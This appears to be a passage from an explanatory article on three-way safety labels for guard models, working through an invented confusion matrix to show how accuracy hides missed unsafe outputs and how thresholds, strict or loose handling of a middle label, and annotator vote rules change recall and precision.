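# Three-way safety labels with a rare unsafe class: annotation, recall, thresholds and human review

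## What is a three-way safety label, and why can a good accuracy score hide missed unsafe outputs?

A three-way safety label classifies a user's message to a language model, or the model's reply, as safe, sensitive or unsafe. Unsafe content is what the operator's policy forbids in nearly every context, such as working instructions for a bomb. Content is sensitive if whether it is acceptable depends on the service, its users and its rules. Everything else is safe. Many systems use only two labels, safe and unsafe.

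A guard model usually does the labelling. This is a classifier, often itself a language model, that runs alongside a chatbot and checks the prompt, the output, or both. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a guard that intercepts a request before the chatbot sees it, so that the system can block the request or show a warning. If the guard checks outputs, the operator can withhold a reply that the chatbot has already written. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents an NVIDIA guard model that checks both prompt and output in one pass. It takes in the user's text, any image, and the reply, and it returns a two-way verdict with an optional list of the rules that the text breaks.

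Prompts and outputs need different tests. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of guard models with three labels, sets out a separate policy for each. A prompt is a problem if it raises a harmful topic or is meant to draw out an unsafe answer, while an output is a problem if it delivers harmful information or advice. A request for bomb instructions is therefore an unsafe prompt, but a chatbot's refusal is a safe output. This means that a count of unsafe prompts doesn't, on its own, show how many outputs are unsafe.

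### Harm categories and severity

A harm category is a kind of harm, and severity is how bad a particular case is. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* separates the two. Its policy has eight categories that apply to outputs, including violence, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, personal information and copyright, plus a ninth for prompts that try to override the chatbot's instructions. It also has three severity levels: safe, "controversial" (the middle label, here called sensitive) and unsafe. A bloody scene in a crime novel and a guide to making a weapon both belong under violence, but few people would want them to get the same severity label.

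Severity scales can have more than three levels and can also account for likelihood. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses four levels: negligible, low, moderate and high. If the worst possible harm from a reply is moderate, the reply counts as low when that harm is improbable, moderate when the chance is more than trivial, and high when the harm is likely. If the worst possible harm is severe, the reply counts as high however unlikely that harm is.

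Confusing category with severity can badly distort a measurement. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) compared three moderation models on the same 258 therapy conversations. OpenAI's model flagged 2% of the material as unsafe, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About nine in ten of Llama Guard's flags fell into a category called "Specialized Advice", which treats specialised medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe, and giving advice is part of a therapist's job. Without those flags, its rate would be roughly 3%, close to the other two. Most of the gap came from differences in what each policy counts as a harm.

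### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, though not wildly so. A chatbot produces 10,000 outputs, of which 9,200 are safe, 700 sensitive and 100 unsafe. A guard model labels all of them, with these results:

| | Labelled safe | Labelled sensitive | Labelled unsafe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Truly safe** | 8,800 | 370 | 30 | 9,200 |
| **Truly sensitive** | 240 | 420 | 40 | 700 |
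| **Truly unsafe** | 15 | 30 | 55 | 100 |
| **Total** | 9,055 | 820 | 125 | 10,000 |

A table like this is a confusion matrix. Each row holds the outputs that truly belong to a particular class, and each column holds the outputs that the guard gave a particular label. The correct verdicts are on the diagonal. The true label is a judgement that people make under a written policy, and for now we assume that judgement is always right.

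The base rate of a class is its share of all outputs in real use. Here it is 1% for unsafe and 7% for sensitive.

An unsafe rate of 1% is higher than the rate in some of the best published figures, which come from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with the GPT-5.4 Thinking model from two weeks in March 2026. Another model graded one reply in each conversation against a list of disallowed kinds of content. It found sexual content in 110 of every 100,000 replies, harassment in 63, hate in 39 and unsafe help with self-harm in about 4. The rates for all eleven kinds of disallowed content add up to roughly 312 per 100,000, or 0.3%. The overall measured rate is at most that high, because one reply can count in two categories.

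The 0.3% figure covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, enterprise accounts, traffic from outside software and conversations with attached files. The replies were also graded by category, so a three-way policy might label some of those counted in the 0.3% as sensitive. Rates also differ between models. The rate for hate more than doubled, from 17.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 39.0 with GPT-5.4. An overall figure also combines categories with very different rates. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) worked with failure categories whose rates spanned four orders of magnitude, though some of those categories concerned deception rather than harmful content.

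A quite different population gives a higher figure. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, gathered 142,808 conversations that people had shared through public links from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude between April 2023 and October 2025. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, marked 1.6% of the chatbots' turns as toxic, while OpenAI's moderation tool marked 3.2%. Toxic is not quite the same thing as unsafe, and people choose which conversations to share, which could tilt the figure either way. Still, the invented 1% sits between the two published estimates. (Datasets that researchers assemble for training can be much richer in unsafe items, as with the 7.18% in the data of Chu and colleagues.)

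How often a sensitive topic comes up is a separate measure from how often a chatbot replies unsafely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 50 in 100,000, show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. That is more than ten times the rate of unsafe self-harm replies that Williams and colleagues measured some months later. The ratio is rough because the two measurements used different methods, but it makes sense that people raise the subject far more often than the chatbot answers it unsafely.

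### Accuracy, recall and precision

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that receive the correct label. The invented guard labels 8,800 + 420 + 55 = 9,275 outputs correctly, so its accuracy is 92.75%, which seems good.

A one-line program that labels every output safe would be right about all 9,200 safe outputs and wrong about the other 800. Its accuracy would be 92%, only three-quarters of a percentage point below the guard's, even though it would miss every unsafe output.

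The guard correctly labels 475 sensitive and unsafe outputs that the one-line program gets wrong, but it mislabels 400 safe outputs that the program gets right. This leaves it ahead by only 75 outputs in 10,000. Accuracy counts each mistake equally, whether the guard has held back a harmless recipe or let through instructions for a bomb.

The low base rate makes this worse. If the guard keeps its performance on safe and sensitive outputs but misses all 100 unsafe ones, its accuracy drops to 92.20%. If it finds all 100, its accuracy rises to 93.20%. The difference is only one percentage point because the class that matters most makes up 1% of the outputs. At the base rate of 0.3% from OpenAI's traffic, the difference would be about a third of a point.

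Recall avoids the problem by looking at one row of the table at a time. Of the items that truly belong to a class, it is the share that the system assigns to that class:

- safe: 8,800 of 9,200, or 95.7%
- sensitive: 420 of 700, or 60%
- unsafe: 55 of 100, or 55%

So a guard with 92.75% accuracy misses 45 of every 100 unsafe outputs. The one-line program has 100% recall on the safe class and 0% on the other two, so recall by class shows a clear difference between the two systems even though their accuracy is similar.

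Recall is also not enough by itself, because a program that labels everything unsafe would have perfect recall on the unsafe class and be useless. Measuring precision as well would reveal this problem. Precision is calculated down a column, and is the share of items the system assigns to a class that truly belong there. The guard labels 125 outputs unsafe and is right about 55, so its precision on unsafe is 44%. The other 70 are false alarms, though 40 of those outputs are sensitive rather than safe.

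Researchers often combine the two measures into one number called F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. It is high only when both are high. For the unsafe class here, F1 is 2 × 0.44 × 0.55 / (0.44 + 0.55), or about 0.49, and for the one-line program it is zero. The 8,800 easy successes on safe outputs do not affect it, which is a good reason to prefer it to accuracy. F1 on the unsafe class is the main metric that Singh and colleagues report for classification. However, F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit an operator who fears a missed bomb recipe more than a false alarm.

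Unlike recall, precision also depends on the base rate. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If unsafe outputs fall from 100 to 31 in 10,000, and the invented guard still has 55% recall and wrongly flags 70 in every 9,900 of the other outputs, it finds about 17 unsafe outputs and raises about 70 false alarms. Its precision falls from 44% to roughly 20%. A precision figure from a test set full of unsafe items is therefore likely to overstate a guard's precision on ordinary traffic.

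### Scores and thresholds

Behind a label there is often a score, a number that expresses how strongly the guard model leans towards unsafe. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, show how to get one from a guard with two labels. The guard is a language model, and the first word that it produces is its verdict. Before it produces that word, it computes a raw number z for each candidate. The score turns the two raw numbers into a value between 0 and 1:

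score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

If the raw numbers are 2 for safe and 1.5 for unsafe, the score is about 0.38. The system treats an output as unsafe if its score is at or above the threshold. Wang and Li give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as example thresholds, and this output would count as unsafe at 0.3 but safe at the other two. A score of 0.38 means a 38% chance of being unsafe only if the guard is well calibrated, which means that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 38 in every 100 outputs with that score would then be unsafe.

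The table above shows results at one threshold, at which 125 outputs score high enough to be labeled unsafe. A lower threshold keeps all 125 and adds more, so recall on unsafe cannot fall. The added outputs would probably include some of the 45 missed unsafe outputs, along with some of the 9,830 safe and sensitive outputs that the guard had not labeled unsafe. Precision usually falls as a result.

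### Two ways to miss an unsafe output

Of the 45 missed outputs, the guard labelled 30 sensitive and 15 safe. Both kinds of mistake count the same in accuracy and in recall on the unsafe class. If the operator lets sensitive outputs through, all 45 reach users, so the distinction also makes no practical difference.

The number of unsafe outputs a guard stops also depends on how the middle label is treated. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts sensitive items as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. In strict mode, the invented guard would stop 85 of the 100 unsafe outputs, compared with 55 in loose mode. But it would stop 945 outputs in total, compared with 125 in loose mode, and the 945 would include 400 whose correct label is safe.

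An operator could also have a person read the 820 outputs labelled sensitive before any of them go out. Thirty of these are unsafe, so the reader would find about one in every 27. The 9,055 outputs that the guard labelled safe include another 15 unsafe ones, or about one in 600. Finding each of those by reading would take more than twenty times as much work, and in most systems nobody would be checking the outputs labelled safe.

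Two guards can therefore have the same 55% recall but differ greatly in use. If one labels all 45 of its misses sensitive and the other labels all 45 safe, an operator who checks the outputs labelled sensitive could in principle recover all of the first guard's misses but none of the second's. Anyone comparing three-way guards needs the whole unsafe row of the table, because recall alone doesn't show how the misses were labelled.

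The middle label still has drawbacks. Wang and Li reject it for their own system because, they argue, it raises the cost of human review, and they offer an adjustable threshold instead. Chu and colleagues find a third class helpful but point out that someone still has to decide what happens to the items in it. That decision determines whether the 30 unsafe outputs in the sensitive column reach users.

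## What does the middle label mean?

In the worked example, an output is sensitive if its acceptability depends on the service, its users and its rules. Published schemes also have a class between safe and unsafe, but it can mean less severe harm, harm that depends on context or policy, or disagreement among the people or models assigning the labels. Some schemes mix these meanings, which makes it harder to know what an operator should do with items given that label.

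### Severity, context and disagreement

*PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 265,000 pairs of questions and chatbot answers. The researchers rated the harm in unsafe pairs as minor, moderate or severe, according to how far it spreads and what it takes to repair. People recover from minor harm quickly and without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires professionals or the government to step in. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and recovery takes national or international resources.

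All three grades fall within unsafe, so "moderate" isn't a middle label in the sense used here. Most three-way policies would call moderate harm unsafe, and only minor harm comes close to sensitive. The classifier that Ji and colleagues trained also did worst on minor harm, with an F1 of 0.49, compared with 0.81 for moderate harm and 0.67 for severe harm.

In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset built at NVIDIA for training guard models. Its middle label, "Needs Caution", covers texts with too little context for a decision. They give the example of a chat assistant for gamers, whose users would probably accept more dark humour than the users of a business product. They also told annotators to choose the label when unsure whether a text was toxic, such as the line "Off-course you want to hurt me!" Someone could write that in a game, as a joke or in fear, and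 the rest of the conversation might show which. More conversation would not settle whether a business product should allow dark humour, because the operator decides that.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tests guard models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. It labels an item "sensitive" if the annotators' votes produce no clear majority. Its example is criticism of Thailand's royal family, which some people consider safe and others unsafe. Insulting the family has legal consequences, while criticising it is legal but some people still find it inappropriate.

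An item can be in the middle under one meaning and not under another. A petty insult does little harm, but annotators may all agree that it does some, and few services want their chatbot to produce it, so it is in the middle for severity only. The lethal dose of a common painkiller is useful to staff at a poison-control centre and dangerous on an app for teenagers. The possible harm is severe, and annotators who know which service they are labelling for may agree, so this item is in the middle for context only. If a chatbot gives instructions for a weapon in slang that half of the annotators don't recognise, they will disagree about the label. The content is severe and no service would allow it, so this item is in the middle for disagreement only.

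The meaning of "sensitive" affects how worrying it is that the invented guard labels 240 sensitive outputs safe. If it means mildly harmful, users see 240 mildly harmful outputs. If it means dependent on context, some of those outputs could do serious harm on some services. If it means that annotators disagreed, some could be unsafe outputs that half the annotators missed.

The "borderline" class in Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025), *Comparative performance of large language models in emotional safety classification*, is harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 rewrote each of 15,869 mental-health posts in three ways. The safe version was hopeful, the borderline version expressed distress or despair without explicit harm, and the unsafe version contained something explicit, such as a weapon or self-harm. The labels therefore mostly measure how explicit a text is, rather than how severe the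 risk is. One of the unsafe examples describes someone witnessing explosions in a war-torn city, which many policies would allow. A veiled hint at suicide would be borderline, although it could be much more urgent.

Each text was also written to fit a label chosen beforehand, so nobody had to decide a hard case, and the three classes are equal in size. The largest model that Pinzuti and colleagues tested reached 87.4% accuracy on the three labels when its prompt included a few examples. Real borderline posts would probably be harder to classify, since people don't write them to fit a label. Three reviewers with a background in psychotherapy checked 210 of the texts, 30 from each category. That makes seven categories, which matches safe plus the six kinds of unsafe, so the reviewers apparently didn't check the borderline texts.

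### How the Qwen Team built its controversial label

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines unsafe content as harmful in most scenarios and safe content as safe in most. Controversial content is harmful in some contexts but not others, or is content whose safety may be open to disagreement across applications. This definition of the middle label is based on context, but the team's method for assigning it has more to do with disagreement between models.

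The team had about 1.19 million training samples, some from human annotators and some synthetic, but few that counted as controversial. It therefore derived the middle label from the safe and unsafe examples:

1. The team split the training data evenly into two parts, A and B.
2. It trained two models on part A, one with a higher share of safe examples and one with a higher share of unsafe examples.
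3. Both models labelled part B. If they agreed on an item, it kept that label. If they conflicted, it became controversial.
4. The team then swapped the parts and repeated the process, so that no model labelled items from its own training data.

The last step includes the swap because a model tends to reproduce the labels it trained on, which would hide many of the conflicts. The team then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct label errors.

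The mix of training examples changes how strict a model is, and the method relies on this. In a preliminary experiment, the team started with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples and then doubled the proportion of safe ones. The model became more permissive, and its labels for some borderline test items changed from unsafe to safe. That makes sense, because a model trained on more safe examples learns to assign "safe" a higher probability.

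However, the team's description of its two models contradicts this result from its own experiment. It says that the model with extra safe examples, called "Strict", tends to predict unsafe, and that the model with extra unsafe examples, called "Loose", tends to predict safe. Most likely, somebody swapped the two proportions when writing up the method. If so, the mistake doesn't affect which items were labelled controversial, because an item gets that label whenever the two models disagree.

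A more serious problem is that no step in this process varies the service, the users or the policy. The two models differ only in their mix of examples, so a disagreement between them shows that an item is near the line between safe and unsafe, but not why. The item may be acceptable on one service and not on another, as the definition requires. But it may also be mild, poorly translated or wrongly labelled in the original data, which the team acknowledges contains errors. The size of the class also depends partly on the choice of mixes, since making them more different would presumably produce more disagreements.

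*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) goes further and turns disagreement between models into a scale of risk. Three guard models judged users' requests about images and chatbots' responses to those requests. One guard, Qwen3Guard, can return three verdicts and the others can return two each, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible combinations. The researchers grouped these into five levels, using existing datasets to check how often items with each combination were unsafe. All three guards must agree for an item to count as "safe core" or "unsafe core". The three levels in between, with "boundary uncertain" in the middle, hold the items on which the guards disagree.

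Human reviewers then chose the riskier item in each pair or declared a tie. Their choices matched the intended order in 80.2% of pairs that were at least two levels apart, but in only 61.8% of pairs from neighbouring levels. So disagreement between guards gives some information about risk, but not much about small differences. It is also a poor guide to severity. A petty insult that all three guards flag goes into unsafe core, while weapon instructions that one guard misses get a lower level.

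### What the strict and loose scores show

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores for the unsafe class, on a scale from 0 to 100, in both strict mode (controversial counts as unsafe) and loose mode (controversial counts as safe). These are the results of the largest version, with 8 billion parameters, on seven English sets of prompts:

| Set of prompts | Strict | Loose |
|---|---:|---:|
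| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis (2024 version) | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |

Qwen3Guard scores 13.9 points lower on ToxicChat but 15.4 points higher on Aegis in strict mode, which treats its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe instead of safe. The Qwen Team concludes that the benchmarks have different policies. The people who labelled ToxicChat seem to have accepted many prompts that Qwen3Guard calls controversial, so flagging them produces false alarms. The Aegis labels are stricter, so letting such prompts through produces misses. A guard with only two labels can't adapt to different policies in this way. WildGuard, an older guard of that kind, scores 89.4 on Aegis and 70.8 on ToxicChat.

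The worked example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that two benchmarks contain the same 10,000 outputs, but one counts the 700 sensitive outputs as unsafe and the other counts them as safe. The invented guard would get these F1 scores:

| | Guard in strict mode | Guard in loose mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Benchmark counts sensitive as unsafe** | 62 | 21 |
| **Benchmark counts sensitive as safe** | 16 | 49 |

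In the first benchmark, 800 outputs are unsafe. In strict mode, the guard flags 945 outputs, of which 545 are unsafe, so its precision is 58% and its recall is 68%. In loose mode, it flags 125 outputs, of which 95 are unsafe, so its precision rises to 76% but its recall falls to 12%. In the second benchmark, only 100 outputs are unsafe, so most of the 945 flags in strict mode are false alarms.

ToxicChat and Aegis contain different prompts, so some of the reversal could come from the prompts rather than the policies. To separate the two, annotators would have to label the same prompts under both policies. Still, a difference in policy is the simplest explanation for such a large reversal.

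The reversal also affects how to read the report's average of 90.0 for the 8B model on these prompts, because the team used the better mode for each benchmark. The average would be 86.2 in strict mode throughout and 86.3 in loose mode, both slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, the best rival guard in the comparison. An operator can reasonably choose the mode that fits its policy, but it must do so without a set of correct answers to show which mode scores higher.

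The choice matters much less for chatbots' replies. Across seven English sets of replies, the two modes differ by 6.3 points on one set and by at most 1.6 on the others. Qwen3Guard also stays ahead of its rivals on these sets in either mode. The Qwen Team suggests that prompts cause more disagreement because some benchmarks are designed to let borderline prompts through and rely on the chatbot to answer them safely, while others are designed to block them before they reach the chatbot.

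To support its claim that the middle label helps, the team compared its 4B model with a version that had only two labels. On ToxicChat, the two-label version scored 71.1, compared with 80.9 for the three-label version in loose mode. On Aegis, it scored 86.1, compared with 90.9 for the three-label version in strict mode. These gains are substantial, but the team could choose between two settings for the three-label version and had only one for the two-label version. A fairer comparison would use a two-label guard with an adjustable threshold, like the one Wang and Li propose.

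The controversial label also seems to partly reflect the guard's uncertainty. On RTP-LX, a set of prompts in many languages, the 8B model's F1 in English is 92.1 in strict mode and 74.8 in loose mode. Across 30 languages outside the ten main ones, it averages 83.9 in strict mode and 43.9 in loose mode. If the benchmark applies the same policy in every language, a difference in policy can't explain why the gap between modes is so much wider in those 30. The guard may be less certain in those languages and so label clearly harmful prompts controversial. Differences between the prompts could also contribute. In either case, testing loose mode only in English could badly mislead an operator about its performance in other languages.

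### Turning three labels into two

Most guards and benchmarks have two labels, so researchers comparing them with a three-way scheme have to decide how to count the middle class. Tasawong and colleagues count sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. They reason that a sensitive prompt isn't harmful in itself but calls for caution, which the chatbot can apply in its response. A sensitive response may still contain risky or ambiguous content, so they take the more conservative option. They also calculated results without the sensitive items but give those results little weight, because handling sensitive items is the main challenge in cultural safety.

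This is a sensible way to divide the work between a prompt check and a response check, but it depends on the chatbot being careful or on another check afterwards. If a guard checks only prompts, a sensitive prompt can lead to a harmful response that nothing stops.

Counting sensitive prompts as safe also makes some of the scores harder to interpret. Tasawong and colleagues used a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, scored out of 100. The 8B version of Llama Guard 3 scored 97.3 on English prompts that native speakers had written to be either safe or unsafe. It scored 56.7 on a set with more sensitive items, made up of English prompts asking for content about things people should not do in a particular country. The second set may well be harder, and counting its sensitive prompts as safe also leaves fewer unsafe ones to find, which tends to lower precision and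 therefore the score.

Ghosh and colleagues leave the mapping to the operator, who can count Needs Caution as unsafe to get a "defensive" guard or as safe to get a "permissive" one. All their experiments use the permissive mapping. Even so, Qwen3Guard scores 3.6 points higher on the Aegis 2.0 prompts in strict mode. If the public test set also uses the permissive mapping, this suggests that Qwen3Guard's controversial items and the annotators' Needs Caution items are mostly different, even though the two labels have similar definitions.

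*Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3Guard's verdicts with human labels on 236 chatbot responses. The verdicts matched the labels for 87.3% of responses in strict mode and 80.9% in loose mode, a difference of 15 responses. This supports treating sensitive responses as unsafe, at least when prompts are designed to draw out harmful answers, as they are in this benchmark.

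Their own solution is to write a rubric for each prompt that lists the harms a response could do and the exceptions that should count as safe. With these rubrics, a language model agreed with the human labels on 95.3% of responses, compared with 87.3% when the same model had only a general safety instruction. The rubrics help because they state how to treat cases that a general instruction leaves open. But the average rubric is about 4,000 characters long and applies to only one prompt, so the method is better suited to testing chatbots than to checking live traffic.

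### The case for only two labels

*A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* (Mysior, Mysior and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses two labels: two dentists judged 2,700 chatbot answers as harmful or not harmful. The researchers argue that unsafe advice is unacceptable for a patient however small the possible harm. They also point out that a system can send every flagged answer to a human before the patient sees it. Mildly and very harmful answers would then go to the same person, so grading the harm would make the labels more subjective without giving the system any information it could use.

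If every flag leads to the same action, this argument is hard to fault. The concern about subjectivity also has some support. Reviewers in the study by Wang and colleagues often failed to put neighbouring levels in the intended order, and the classifier from Ji and colleagues performed worst on minor harm.

The dental labels also had a middle state, because sometimes only one of the two dentists marked an answer as harmful. Mysior and colleagues counted those answers as harmful. This is cautious and fits their purpose, but the combined label no longer shows which answers the dentists disagreed about.

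Sending every flag to a human can also take a lot of reviewers' time. When the researchers tested their own classifier on 420 answers, it wrongly flagged 122 harmless ones and missed 28 harmful ones. They prefer false alarms to misses, but acknowledge that so many false alarms add to the reviewers' work and could make the system less usable. In the worked example, a human would have to read all 945 outputs that the guard labels non-safe. At the same rates, a chatbot that produces ten million outputs a day would leave reviewers with 945,000 to read each day.

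A middle label is useful when it leads to a different action. A company could use the same guard for a game and a business product, allowing sensitive outputs in the game and blocking them in the business product. A system could let a sensitive prompt through but apply strict mode to the response. If context is missing, the chatbot could ask the user what they mean, since a human reviewer who saw only the same few words could decide no better than the guard. For someone who expresses despair without mentioning self-harm, a supportive reply that says where to get help is probably better than a blocked conversation.

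An adjustable threshold on a two-label guard can do some of what a middle label does, especially if the middle label means less severe harm or uncertainty, because a score can rank content by either. It works less well for content that is acceptable on some services but not others. Suppose the guard gives the lethal dose of a painkiller a score of 0.9. A poison-control centre could raise its threshold to 0.95 to let that answer through, but it would also let through any bomb instructions that score 0.9. With a separate label for content that depends on the service, it could allow the dose and still block the bomb instructions, if the guard can tell the two apart.

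## How do annotators assign the labels, and how far do they agree?

In the worked example, the true label of every output was known. In practice, annotators assign the labels and sometimes disagree. Their methods determine how many outputs count as unsafe, and every recall figure depends on that count.

### From a written policy to a set of labels

Examples of borderline cases are often the most useful part of a written policy. Tasawong and colleagues gave their annotators a definition and an example for each label. Their example of a sensitive prompt is a request for help writing to the King of Thailand to criticise the Thai government, which may upset some people but hurts nobody. They also gave annotators a rule for a common case, which is that a refusal is always safe, whatever the prompt asked for.

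A first draft of annotation guidelines rarely covers all the hard cases. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) describes AIMS, a dataset of prompts that are hard for classifiers. The researchers finished its guidelines only after all six annotators had labelled the same 30 prompts as a pilot.

Annotators usually get some training before they start labelling, and may have to pass a test. Tasawong and colleagues hired 50 students who speak Southeast Asian languages, gave them ten items each and checked the results by hand. A test this short can exclude people who have misunderstood the task, but it can't measure how well they recognise unsafe content. Even if five of the ten items were unsafe, someone who recognises only 70% of such items would get all five right about one time in six. Ghosh and colleagues kept training annotators throughout their project, in compulsory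 group sessions about every two weeks on the most common discrepancies.

Annotators also need the right context. Li and colleagues showed their annotators the prompt, the whole dialogue, the response and a detailed specification of the relevant harm. Ghosh and colleagues asked for one label per conversation to save effort, but an unsafe label didn't show whether the problem was the user's message or the chatbot's reply, so they had to use three language models to label the replies in those conversations.

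Each annotator should work without seeing anyone else's answer. Otherwise, high agreement may only show that they all accepted the same suggestion. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate phones, two experts labelled outputs without seeing each other's judgements, the automated scores or the names of the models. Besides labelling a case, they could flag it as ambiguous. This keeps "I'm not sure" separate from "this is sensitive", whereas Ghosh and colleagues' Needs Caution label covers both.

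A third expert then adjudicated the flagged cases, making the final decision on each. The researchers rightly calculated agreement before this step, because adjudication removes the disagreement they were measuring. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for judging the behaviour of AI agents, reviewers settled the unresolved cases but stored the final labels separately from the individual ones. The researchers also dropped 8 of the 251 sampled items. Dropping items can make a benchmark look more clear-cut than its source material if those items are the hardest.

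The last step is an audit. Project leads working with Ghosh and colleagues rechecked a random sample of at least 15 of every 100 completed items and sent the annotators corrections with short explanations. Random audits work less well for a rare class, because they include few examples of it. If 1% of 2,000 outputs are unsafe, a 15% audit covers 300 outputs, of which only about three are unsafe. An operator worried about the unsafe class would do better to recheck every output that any annotator marked unsafe or sensitive, plus a random sample of the rest.

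In a more thorough audit, a second person relabels everything. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), a second radiologist relabelled 865 answer options under the same written rules as the first. The two agreed on 79.4% of options for the label "unsafe" but on only 59.8% for "high-risk". Both are yes-or-no labels, so two people choosing by coin toss would agree half the time. The researchers conclude that a second radiologist could reproduce the labels, but this seems too strong for "high-risk".

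### How votes become a label

When annotators disagree, researchers need a rule for combining their votes. The choice of rule has a large effect on a rare class. Suppose that each annotator recognises 80% of unsafe outputs and wrongly marks 2% of all other outputs as unsafe, and that their mistakes are independent. For the 10,000 outputs in the worked example, of which 100 are unsafe, the expected results are:

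| An output counts as unsafe if marked by | Unsafe outputs included | Other outputs included | Share of the class that is truly unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One annotator working alone | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| Any of three annotators | 99 | 582 | 15% |
| At least two of three | 90 | 12 | 88% |
| At least three of four | 82 | fewer than 1 | over 99% |
| All three of three | 51 | fewer than 1 | over 99% |

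If one unsafe vote out of three is enough, the unsafe class includes almost every unsafe output, but about six in seven outputs in the class don't belong there. Each extra annotator can add only a few of the 100 unsafe outputs but mislabels more of the other 9,900. If all three must agree, almost every output in the class is unsafe, but half of the unsafe outputs are left out. A test based on those labels would count a guard's correct flags on the missing outputs as false alarms. Real annotators often make the same mistakes, such as missing the same slang, so extra votes probably help less than the table shows.

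In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the health company Sword Health, tested its system for detecting risk in conversations with simulated patients. They used the most cautious rule, counting a message as risky if any psychologist flagged it, because missing a real risk could lead to a death. They also told the psychologists to prioritise safety when in doubt, which made the labels even more cautious.

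The results of this rule also depend on the number of annotators. All five psychologists labelled the conversations for 60 of the 200 patient profiles, and three labelled the rest, so the same message was more likely to count as risky if all five labelled it. With the invented annotators, going from three to five would raise the number of wrongly included outputs from 582 to 951.

The damage was probably smaller in the actual study, because risk was common in its conversations. The researchers drew equal numbers of stories about safe situations, self-harm and harm to others, so about two-thirds of the conversations should have contained risk. In the final labels, the share was 75% (499 of 662). Some of the difference could be false alarms, but some simulated patients may also have expressed risk the researchers hadn't planned.

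Tasawong and colleagues took a majority vote among four annotators. If annotators choose only between safe and unsafe, a two-two split leaves no majority, and the item is labelled sensitive. The invented annotators would then label 82 of the 100 unsafe outputs unsafe, 15 sensitive and 3 safe. About 23 other outputs would also be labelled sensitive. The unsafe class is therefore small and almost entirely correct, and most of the unsafe outputs it misses are in the sensitive class, where a later check could still find them.

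However, it isn't clear whether the annotators had only two choices, as the main text says, because their guide has them choose between safe, sensitive and harmful. With three choices, an item could be labelled sensitive either because the annotators agreed on that label or because they didn't agree on any, and the final label doesn't show which. The sensitive class is also large, with 996 of the 3,225 prompt-response pairs in the resulting set, which includes translations, compared with only 181 in the harmful class.

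Researchers can also keep the votes instead of reducing them to one label. In *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 Polish texts for five kinds of harm, with an average of seven or eight ratings per text. The researchers trained their guard on the share of votes, known as a soft label. If 66% of raters called a text hateful, its target score for hate was 0.66. For testing, they needed a yes or no, so they counted a text as harmful if at least 60% of raters had said so.

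A soft label lets an operator choose the cut-off later. A low cut-off works like accepting any single vote, and a high one like requiring unanimity. Small changes to the cut-off can matter, because seven people can produce only eight vote shares. Four votes out of seven is 57%, so a 60% cut-off requires five. The invented annotators would give at least five votes to 85 of the 100 unsafe outputs, and at least four to 97. The shares are also noisy. If the whole pool of volunteers is evenly split on a text, seven chosen at random will still give it five or more votes 23% of the time.

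When annotators can vote for a middle label, an item's final label may depend on how researchers count those votes. For example, if an item gets one vote each for safe, Needs Caution and unsafe, counting Needs Caution as safe makes the item safe by two votes to one, and counting it as unsafe reverses the result.

### How to measure agreement

Ghosh and colleagues collected at least three labels per item from a pool of 12 annotators and report agreement of about 74%, but they don't say how they calculated it. If 74% is the agreement between pairs of annotators, and each item has three votes for one of two labels, then all three agreed on only 61% of items. If it is the share of items on which all three agreed, then pairs agreed 83% of the time. The figure also depends on whether two annotators count as agreeing when both consider a text unsafe but name different harms. *AURA-Eval* reports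 that all three annotators agreed on 70 of 84 items (83%) when labelling the safety of actions, which means that pairs agreed 89% of the time.

When unsafe items are rare, annotators can have high raw agreement even if they often disagree about which items are unsafe. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items and each marks 15 unsafe, but only 5 of those items are the same. Neither marks the other 975, so they agree on whether an item is unsafe in 980 cases, or 98%. But each annotator agrees with only 5 of the other's 15 unsafe labels, so their agreement on the unsafe class is 33%.

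Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

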